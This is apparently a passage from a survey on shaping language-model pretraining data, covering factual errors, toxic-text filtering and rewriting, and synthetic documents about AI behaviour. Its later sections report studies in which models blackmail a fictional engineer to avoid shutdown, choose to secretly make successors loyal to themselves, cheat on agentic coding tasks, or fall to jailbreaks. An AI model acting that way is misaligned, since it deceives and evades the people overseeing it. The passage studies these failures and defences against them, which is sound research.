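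Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, built a test from pages that such a filter rejects. They ran DCLM-Baseline's classifier on a web corpus and looked among the low-scoring documents for pairs that contradicted each other on a fact. For example, one page gave Mother Teresa's birthday as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. They kept 1,094 questions for which independent, authoritative sources supported both answers, and asked 32 models to answer them from memory. Within one family of models, Qwen3.5, size mattered a lot.

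| Parameters | Gave both answers | Gave only one | Gave neither or added a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |
| 9 billion | 12.3% | 46.3% | 41.5% |
| 27 billion | 19.5% | 55.5% | 25.1% |
| 397 billion | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |

The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52.4% of the questions and failed completely on only 2.4%. Models were more likely to give both answers when more documents supported the less common one. The pages a strict filter discards therefore contain facts, and large models can recall many of them.

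The test does not measure how much filtering harms factual accuracy, because Pan and colleagues did not train models with and without the rejected pages. The models could also have learned many of these facts elsewhere, since other sources supported every answer. *It's All Training* provides more direct evidence. On subjects outside SYNTH's source articles, the largest SYNTH model answered less often than the web-trained OLMoE and was less accurate when it did answer. The two models differed in more than their data, but phi-4's developers saw a similar loss of general knowledge when they trained a model on synthetic text alone.

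### Misconceptions and other repeated errors

Models trained on broad web text also learn common human mistakes. In 2022, Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a myth or misconception. In the original tests, larger models tended to be less truthful because they had learned to imitate human writing more closely. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites the benchmark as a reminder that wrong answers don't always come from random guessing.

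Post-training has since reduced this kind of error. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies, including the one behind InstructGPT, in which post-training made models less likely to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This fits the idea that post-training mainly selects among what a base model has already learned. The web contains both the myths and their corrections, so post-training can make a model more likely to give the corrections, but it can't help the model give a birthday it has never seen.

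Whether a model learns an error also depends on whether the error is consistent. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a right solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors, and in the other they followed the same false rule for every problem of a type. Krestnikov compared the probability of the right solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions that each version's type of error could have produced. A model that only copied the training frequencies would give the right solution a probability of 50%.

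With 86 million parameters, the right solution got 59.0% against random errors and 48.8% against the consistent rule. In a similar experiment with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it got 55% to 57% and 49% to 51%. These models therefore slightly favoured the right solution over random errors but had no preference between it and a consistent wrong rule. Smaller models showed no preference in either case, although the measure is less reliable for them.

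When errors are scattered, each wrong answer is also less common. If half of the solutions are right and the other half are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each wrong answer gets only 5%, so a model that gives its most likely answer will be right. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with consistent ones. When false solutions followed one rule and made up 60% of the training text, a model preferred the false solution in 72% of cases. When they made up 80% of the text, it did so in 90% of cases.

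A test with ordinary prose gave the same result for consistent errors. Krestnikov mixed Wikipedia paragraphs with altered copies in which, for example, "France" always became "Japan" and "Paris" always became "Tokyo". The models did not prefer the originals. One false rule in the mathematics tests, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution, was an exception, and the reason is unclear. All of these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

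Typing errors and misremembered dates tend to differ from one web page to another, while a myth appears in much the same form on each page that repeats it. Filtering for accuracy is therefore most useful for claims that many pages get wrong in the same way. Such claims may be rare among textbook facts, for which Mohri and colleagues found at least 12 supporting pages for every refuting one.

Synthetic text carries a similar risk. If a corpus maker rewrites a passage 100 times, a mistake in that passage can appear in 100 different wordings, all of which agree. A fact that the teacher model learned incorrectly can spread in the same way. Checking the source passages and comparing the teacher model's output with outside sources is therefore more useful than looking for disagreements within the finished corpus.

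### Adding new facts through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model to fill gaps in its knowledge can make it hallucinate more. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that models hallucinated more as the share of new knowledge in the fine-tuning data increased. Kalai and colleagues add that hallucinations can fall at first and rise only later in training.

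A likely reason is that fine-tuning on a fact the model hasn't learned, such as someone's birth date, also trains it to answer confidently when it lacks the information. Another 2024 study supports this. It found that when fine-tuned models are given questions they can't answer, their responses resemble the answers in unfamiliar fine-tuning examples. Examples that answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" should therefore teach a model to decline.

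Fine-tuning can also damage what the model already knows. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), researchers pre-trained models on facts about one group of people and fine-tuned them on facts about another. The models quickly became worse at recalling facts about the first group and learned those about the second more slowly. Adding facts about the first group to the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss. The models had begun making overconfident errors about unfamiliar people as soon as they acquired knowledge, and overcoming those errors took many training steps.

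New knowledge should therefore usually go into pre-training or midtraining, where a developer can repeat each fact in several wordings among plenty of general text. The question-and-answer examples in fine-tuning should mostly cover facts the base model already knows, and include questions it should decline. When a user asks about a fact too rare or recent to train on, a search tool can supply the source.

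## Toxic and harmful text: leaving it out, labelling it or rewriting it

Toxic text raises a different problem from false text. A developer doesn't want a model to write insults or threats, but may want it to recognise them, whether to moderate a forum or to notice that a request is abusive. Text about crime or cruelty can also be accurate and worth learning from. A developer has four main options:

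1. Remove the text before pre-training.
2. Keep it and correct the model's behaviour in post-training.
3. Keep it with labels, so that the model learns to tell it apart from other text.
4. Rewrite it, keeping the facts and adding an explanation of what is harmful.

All but the second approach need software that finds the harmful text. Much of the research relies on the Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Its maker, Jigsaw, trained it on forum comments that people had rated for profanity, insults, threats and hostility toward groups. The tool sometimes flags neutral text, and it measures tone more than danger, so a polite answer that helps someone commit fraud could score close to zero.

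### What removing toxic text costs

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on differently filtered text. In one series, they filtered C4, a cleaned web collection, by removing documents with a Perspective toxicity score above a cut-off. They then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared it with a model trained on all of C4.

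| Documents removed | Share of text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 (reverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity, even after fine-tuning for that task. Models trained with the reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents, were the best at recognising toxicity on every dataset.

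Longpre and colleagues note that the lower question-answering scores may be due to having less text. But the reverse filter removed more text than the 0.9 cut-off did and still raised the score, so the kind of text probably matters too. Documents with high toxicity scores also tended to score higher for quality. Books are an example, since a novel can combine careful prose with swearing and sex. Removing books from another collection, the Pile, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and recognition by 1.3%. But filtering for quality made the models' output more toxic.

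*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a small experiment that separates the effect of removing toxic text from the effect of having less text. In its training corpus, 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Dropping them significantly reduced the model's social bias and slightly harmed its performance. Dropping the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much but harmed performance equally, so the harm came from having less text. A developer with trillions of tokens can easily replace a few per cent of them, so for large models, being less able to recognise toxic text is probably the more serious drawback.

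### Cleaning the corpus repeatedly

Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes filtering in several rounds. A model trained on the corpus scores every document against a written set of rules, and the developer deletes the documents that break them. A new model trained on the remaining text then repeats the process. If each round removes a share *p* of the harmful documents still present, the share left after *n* rounds is

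(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For example, if the first round removes 80% of the harmful documents and the second removes half of the rest, 10% remain.

The proposal is supported by theory but no experiments, and the formula depends on each round catching something new. A filter with fixed blind spots would miss the same harmful documents in the second round as in the first, so *p* would fall to zero. Young suggests that harmful text might stand out more clearly to a model trained on clean text, but acknowledges that the filter could get worse if models need to see harmful text to recognise it. Longpre and colleagues' results point toward the second possibility.

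Young also gives a limit on the useful text lost:

share of useful text kept ≥ 1 − S × B / U,

where S is the share of harmful documents removed, U the number of useful documents and B the number that are both useful and harmful. If B is 1% of U, even removing every harmful document would cost at most 1% of the useful text. But the limit holds only if the filter never deletes harmless documents and does not delete useful harmful documents at a higher rate than other harmful ones. Real filters make the first kind of mistake regularly.

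The proposal's main strength is that people can check the result, because documents are much easier to read than a network's parameters. If reviewers read 3,000 random documents and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one document in 1,000 is harmful. But a corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to about a million harmful ones. Reviewers could also miss a danger that arises only when a model combines several individually harmless documents.

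### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

If models need to see toxic text to recognise it, more of it might also make them easier to correct. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this idea. It rests on an account of how networks store concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of change in the network's internal numbers. A network has to store more concepts than it has independent directions, so some of them overlap. The team measures the overlap for concept *i* as

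entanglement = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts *j*,

where each v is a direction of length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

Suppose a developer pushes a model one unit away from toxicity, and the direction for medical vocabulary overlaps with the toxicity direction by 0.8. The push also moves the model 0.8 units along the medical direction, which may damage its medical writing. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect is a quarter as large. In a tiny network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, rare patterns became less entangled as the training data included more examples of them.

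In their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of text from C4 plus varying amounts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. 4chan's share ranged from 0% to 25%, which brought the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of individual parts of each network. Average accuracy was about one percentage point higher with 25% 4chan text than with none, and more of the classifiers reached high accuracy.

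They also compared ways of making the models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal state away from the toxicity direction as it generates text. The table gives toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% forum text | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% forum text |
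|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Request in the prompt to avoid toxicity | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Training on forum text made the base model more toxic, but after every correction method, that model was less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. The difference was large with preference training and very small with training on example answers. Preference training also lowers the probability of bad answers, so it may benefit more from a model that can clearly distinguish them from good ones.

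Strong steering made the model much less fluent. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means it gave the right next token, on average, a little over half the probability it had before. A fairer comparison uses steering strengths that leave the two models about equally fluent, which are medium for the forum-trained model (loss 2.85) and strong for the clean model (2.88). At these strengths, the forum-trained model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on a second set of prompts (14.3 against 13.3).

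Larger shares of forum text brought little or no further benefit. After preference training, toxicity was 26.9 with 15% forum text and 29.3 with 20%. General knowledge hardly changed, with MMLU scores between 31.2% and 32.8% at equal training length.

The benefit for harmful requests is less certain. Without steering, the attack success rate was 80% for the clean model and 82% for the one with 10% forum text. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46% and 38.5%. The test used only 200 prompts, so chance could explain the 7.5-point gap.

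The team trained each version only twice. C4 also has far less toxic text than an ordinary web crawl, so much of the gain may come from giving the model its first substantial exposure to abusive text. Because a typical crawl already provides some exposure, the experiment is stronger evidence against very strict toxicity filters than for adding forum posts.

### Labelling harmful text

With labels, a model can learn from bad text without imitating it later. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier and put one of two special tokens in front of it, depending on whether the sentence was acceptable. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence. To get acceptable text from the trained model, they started its output with the token for acceptable sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li's marker for useful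 biographies works similarly.

The models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of their output was 0.0141 with ordinary pre-training and 0.0011 with labels. The model trained with labels did about as well as the ordinary one on tests of language understanding.

Korbak and colleagues also tried to stop models from producing personal information and from breaking a style guide for Python code. Filtering worked well in all three tasks and better than labels on code style. But for personal information and code, it damaged general ability more than any other method, as measured by how closely a model's output matched that of a much more capable model. The model trained on labelled text also solved fewer programming problems than one trained in the ordinary way.

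One experiment tested whether labels could be added later in training by introducing them at different points in runs of equal length. Models with labels from the start produced about 1.3 pieces of personal information, such as names or addresses, per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.8 when labels came only in the second half of training and 2.3 when they came only in the last tenth. Even a tenth is a much larger share of training than most developers give to fine-tuning.

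The labelling software also graded the results, so it would probably miss the same kinds of harmful text in testing that it missed in training. Labels also did not make the models fully safe. When the team kept searching for prompts that produced bad output, every model's scores kept getting worse through ten rounds.

### Rewriting harmful text with an explanation

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined filtering, rewriting and labelling to pretrain models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5 and treated them according to their score.

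1. Documents that scored 0 stayed as they were.
2. A language model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, adding context and explaining the risks. It used 12 formats, including podcasts and classroom lessons. For example, it turned a web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
3. Documents that scored 4 or 5 became conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and the other person politely declines, gives a reason and, where possible, suggests an alternative.
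4. A language model turned those conversations into "moral education", articles explaining why the behaviour is wrong.

The rewritten material totalled about 100 billion tokens. Every model then received the same general and safety fine-tuning, after which all had low attack success rates. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics.

| Pre-training text | Attack success rate after benign fine-tuning |
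|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Documents scoring 0, plus rewritten documents | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus labels and guided decoding | about 8% |

Training only on safe text gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues think the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material because it had never seen any. The five-point rise is modest but fits the earlier evidence that filtering weakens recognition. The much larger drop from 43.8% to 20.0% came from adding text that discusses harm and shows how to respond to it.

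For the last row, the team inserted a warning token at random places in harmful text, at about 5% of positions. As the finished model wrote an answer, guided decoding compared several possible continuations at each step, discarded the half with the highest predicted chance of leading to the warning token, and chose the most probable of the rest. A model trained with the warning token only in fine-tuning had an attack success rate of about 30%, so the label had to be part of pre-training to have its full effect.

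General ability barely changed. Average scores on nine benchmarks ranged from 42.7% to 43.5%, compared with 42.8% for raw text. TriviaQA scores fell from 35.2% to 33.3% when the training data combined rewritten text, refusals and moral education. Rewriting may have removed some facts.

Scoring errors can also cause harmless text to be lost. One model that the team tried as a scorer gave a harmless article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, citing "potential radiation exposure" from the sun. The team chose a different model for the main experiments, but still preferred strict scoring to miss as little harmful text as possible. A developer who deletes everything scored above 0 would therefore lose harmless pages too, while rewriting keeps at least some of their content.

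Evidence on whether this training makes a model refuse too much is mixed. Maini and colleagues found no such effect on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. But *Beyond Safe Data*, a later paper from Tsinghua University, tested their published model on ordinary requests and rated 88.7% of its answers helpful, compared with 93.7% for the paper's own standard model. On a test of following precise instructions, the published model scored 13.1% and the standard model 27.4%. The two models differed in post-training as well as pre-training, so the rewritten text may not be the cause of these gaps.

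Other rewriting experiments had different goals and mixed results. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting a corpus before training made a model substantially less toxic, but also made its writing slightly worse, with almost no effect on other tasks. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, having a large model rewrite toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias much less than deleting them did. The rewriting model may have introduced its own biases. Rewriting therefore seems more useful for preserving knowledge and teaching a model how to respond than for removing all prejudice.

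### When to introduce these measures

Maini and colleagues applied their measures from the first step of pre-training. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a team with some of the same members trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and varied when the measures began. Some models had the rewritten text, refusals and labels from the start. Others trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the run, and one group did so throughout.

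The best time to start the measures depended on how the model produced its answers. With ordinary decoding, base models and fine-tuned models were usually safest if the measures began after 20% or 60% of the tokens. After benign fine-tuning, starting at about 20% worked best. With guided decoding, it was usually best to start immediately, perhaps because the model then had more time to learn what the warning token meant. However, models with guided decoding resisted one automated attack better if the measures had started late.

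Training on safe text throughout again produced the least safe base model. This supports the earlier result, though both studies used the same datasets and much of the same pipeline. The same result from an independent team using different text would be stronger evidence.

Starting early also seemed to help general knowledge. TriviaQA scores were 12.7% when the measures began immediately, 10.0% when they began 20% of the way through training, 5.8% when they began at 60%, and 6.0% with safe text only. Rewritten documents may supply facts that the safe set lacks. But Maini and colleagues found almost no difference in TriviaQA scores between raw text and safe text alone, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

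A later start also means less safety material in total, which makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that the models with the most safety material were not always the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the results. They suggest that a model may learn safety lessons better once it has a basic grasp of language. The evidence so far supports introducing such material within roughly the first fifth of pre-training, but is not enough to show whether it is better to start at the first step or somewhat later.

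### Adding safety judgements to the text

A model trained only on safe text may still learn enough to give harmful answers, because models can combine facts. The Tsinghua team showed this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. Some training texts named a drug and described its good or bad effect. Others started from a harmful effect and named a drug that would cause it. The team counted only the second kind as unsafe, since a patient may have a good reason to ask about side effects.

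They trained models with 135 million parameters on several versions of this text and taught all of them to refuse requests for ways to cause harm. Filtering out the unsafe texts did not stop the models from being able to answer such requests, because they could work backwards from the side effects. After benign fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 43.2% with filtering and 62.0% with rewriting. The rewriting followed a simple template that called the effect dangerous, a much weaker version of Maini and colleagues' method. Removing every mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

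Their alternative is to insert frequent safety judgements into the training text. Software divides each document into passages of up to about 100 words, and after each passage a small classifier adds a note marking it as safe or naming the type of harm. The text ends after an unsafe passage and its note. The model learns to write these notes itself and to stop when it has written something harmful. In the invented world, this lowered the attack success rate to 2.2% and kept accuracy at 75.0%.

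The team also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, adding the notes at different stages. They measured how often the models gave unsafe answers under an attack that makes a model continue from the start of a harmful reply.

| Where the model learned to write safety judgements | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% |
| Pre-training only | 65.5% |
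| Post-training only | 17.7% |
| Both | 7.5% |

Notes added in pre-training had no effect on their own, because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without them. Combined with post-training that also used the notes, they more than halved the remaining rate. These results count against the idea that pre-training can replace later safety training. They also fit the evidence that ordinary safety training is often shallow, since the notes keep the model checking its answer after the first few words.

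Protection against benign fine-tuning depended on who controlled the model. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that after benign fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 0% of the time when the company offering the model mixed about 30 examples from the original post-training into a customer's data and made every answer begin with a safety judgement. Without those two precautions, the rate was 20.75%. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, it was 7% with the precautions and 79.5% without them. Safety judgements offer much less protection for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can leave the precautions out.

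### Choosing a treatment for each kind of harm

The case for keeping some toxic text doesn't automatically apply to text about dangerous subjects such as weapons, which needs a separate justification. A model has to distinguish hostile uses of words from ordinary ones to refuse abuse, and examples of both help, but it may be able to refuse questions about a whole subject just by detecting that the subject is unfamiliar. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models could still recognise a subject, such as medicine, after filters had removed it from their training data. Removing individual tokens made it easier to teach refusals on that subject later, whereas removing whole documents made it harder.

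For abusive language, a light filter that removes only the worst pages is better than trying to remove all of it. The developer can label or rewrite much of the rest and add examples of good responses. Similarly, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding descriptions of good AI behaviour improved models more than filtering out discussion of bad AI behaviour did. A developer who can't afford to rewrite billions of tokens can still label them, because a small classifier costs far less to run than a model that writes new text.

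The main uncertainty is whether these results hold for larger models, because most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 2 billion parameters. Larger models may learn to recognise harm from fewer examples. When the Tsinghua team taught models to write safety judgements only in post-training, the models' ability to classify harmful text improved rapidly with size, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. Models that had also seen the notes in pre-training were still better at every size, but the gap was smaller for the larger ones. For large models, the team suggests adding notes only to a later part of the pre-training text, which would require fewer notes and might keep much of the benefit.

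## Text about how AI systems behave

Web text includes a lot about AI, from science fiction about machines that turn on their makers to research papers on how a model might deceive its developers. Most of this text isn't toxic, and much of it is useful. But a model trained on it might learn to predict bad behaviour from AI systems, and then behave badly itself when a prompt describes it as an AI system.

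### How a model could learn its role from its training text

A writer known as Janus argued in 2022 that a base model can imitate many characters and infers from the prompt which one to imitate. If most of the AI characters in its training text lie or resist being shut down, an assistant built from that model might do the same in situations that post-training did not cover.

Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. (Misaligned behaviour conflicts with what a model's developers intend.) Turner proposed changing the training data rather than asking people to stop writing about the risks of AI. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

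The idea works only if a model turns descriptions into behaviour. Suppose the training text includes articles saying that a certain assistant always answers in German. A model whose prompt includes that assistant's name might then answer in German, even though it has never seen any of the assistant's answers.

### Adding and removing text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the first controlled test. The team trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The first model trained on ordinary text. For the second, the team used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL 9000. The list flagged 9.3% of the pre-training text, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. The third and fourth models trained on ordinary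 text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly or well, respectively.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The bad action always offers something that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown.

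Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and similar sources, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose well and about as many in which it chose badly. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. The 1,503 questions based on textbooks had no matching documents. The table shows the share of bad choices before post-training.

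| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give bad choices 50% of the time, so the ordinary model and the one trained on bad examples were both fairly close to chance. The bad examples also made no difference on questions without matching documents. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that stories about bad AI create a preference for bad behaviour. It is much stronger evidence that good examples help, because they reduced bad choices almost as much on questions without matching documents as on questions with them. But even the questions without matching documents were similar to the documents, because the same model wrote all the questions from the same kind of literature.

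Filtering helped less, perhaps because it left the model with little information about how an AI system should act. On personality tests, the filtered model scored higher than the ordinary one for manipulative and callous traits, though the team thinks its answers were closer to random. Adding good examples lowered two of these traits, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but barely changed general ones such as openness. Filtering also makes a model less useful to people studying the risks of AI, because it removes much of the text about those risks.

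### What remains after post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. The team tested them with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

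Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also made fewer bad choices than the ordinary one. Post-training may have suppressed bad behaviour more easily because the model had learned more about it, much as training on abusive forum posts made other models easier to correct.

Without the system prompt, the model trained on good examples became slightly worse during post-training. The team thinks this happened because the synthetic documents were about deception and power-seeking by AI systems, while the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic language and people misusing the model.

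The benefit of good examples persisted after benign fine-tuning. But the examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in unrelated situations. The study is also limited because each question requires a single choice, which is far simpler than a long task with real tools. The team trained each model only once and did not use reinforcement learning.

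### Late in training or from the start

Good examples also worked when they came late. The team added them to one model only during midtraining, and to another only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. Both used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, a tenth as much as in the main experiment. Before post-training, the late examples had a larger effect than examples spread throughout. After post-training, the model with examples throughout made bad choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with examples only at the end. A developer can therefore get most of this benefit from an existing base model without repeating pre-training.

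Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points.

| Test | Ordinary text | Good examples throughout | Good examples at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85% | 74% | 83% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 66% | 55% | 63% |
| MMLU | 53% | 51% | 47% |
| Average of all seven | 49% | 45% | 47% |

With one run per version, some of these differences may be due to chance.

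Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found more reason to start early. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, they added comments in the assistant's voice to the pre-training text. They wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted the assistant to have. For about 10% of the documents, a language model read up to a random point and wrote a first-person comment on the passage in light of the constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only 0.55% to the training text. A special token marked each comment as the assistant's, and the same token later introduced the assistant's answers in conversations.

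Some models saw these comments throughout pre-training, and others only in midtraining. Among models with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, those with early comments followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. They also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others favoured learning and creativity. Late comments had little effect on any of these results, but they were enough to protect against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

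The advantage of early comments grew with scale. On risky choices, it was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger model. The advantage also shrank when the example answers in post-training did not express the same character as the comments.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the documents added late in training described situations similar to the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas less similar to the training text. Text added late may be enough to teach a model how to behave in the situations it describes, while broader values may take longer to learn. However, the evidence for starting early comes from one team, whose models had no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning.

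### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the documents from *Alignment Pretraining* on a much more capable pre-trained model, similar in size to the company's reasoning model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples, while a third copy skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar tasks, with no safety training.

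On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the gaps were smaller than in the first study. On seven tests in a chat format, the copies with good and bad examples did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the third. The copy with good examples did better on a test of blackmail, and the one with bad examples did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The team also gave the models tasks as agents, including programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. Average scores on these tasks did not differ significantly.

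This counts against the simplest version of self-fulfilling misalignment, which predicts that bad examples make a model worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may help by making the subject of good and bad AI behaviour more prominent. That would also fit the surprisingly good result for bad examples in the first study. But the experiment used only one kind of document and added it without general text, so other documents might work better.

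Anthropic had more success with different documents. In earlier tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think this happened mainly because safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, so when the model could act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training about AI characters, probably from science fiction. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

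The team trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI characters who behave that way. They then fine-tuned it on general conversations. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these methods for every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

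That persistence does not contradict OpenAI's result, because Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this test rewarded harmless behaviour and OpenAI's rewarded only skill. The results on fiction are harder to reconcile. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, worked far less well than its targeted documents. Those novels are mostly plot and scenery, whereas Anthropic's stories often narrate how the AI character reaches a decision. This may be why Anthropic's stories worked better, although the models were also very different.

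Fine-tuning also worked better when the examples included reasons. Across three tests of harmful behaviour, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on 30 million tokens in which an AI resisted very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI thinking through its values, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% when the model was instead fine-tuned on only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gave users careful advice on their own ethical dilemmas. These experiments began with a finished model, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the 19% from documents.

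### When fine-tuning points the other way

Documents about good conduct may matter most when fine-tuning does not determine a model's motives. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models received the same fine-tuning but adopted different values because they had first trained on documents describing different principles.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily such an effect breaks. The researchers invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

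When the motives later conflicted, a model with about 110 billion parameters followed the charter in 90% of cases if it had trained on the charter documents. If it had trained on the profit documents, it chose profit in 92%. The team then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter in 13% of cases and the profit-trained model chose profit in 46%.

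The earlier toy model, in which fine-tuning shifts weight between different writers, makes this less surprising. Examples that fit both motives leave the odds unchanged. Starting from odds of 9:1 for the charter, 164 examples that were each only 2.5% more likely to come from a profit-seeker would lower the charter's share to

9 / (9 + 1.025¹⁶⁴) ≈ 14%.

The real examples were much stronger evidence than that, because a dispatcher who followed the charter would not have made those choices.

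The charter-trained models with and without the conflicting examples described the charter about equally well and were equally likely to endorse it, so a developer who only asked a model about its principles could miss the difference between them.

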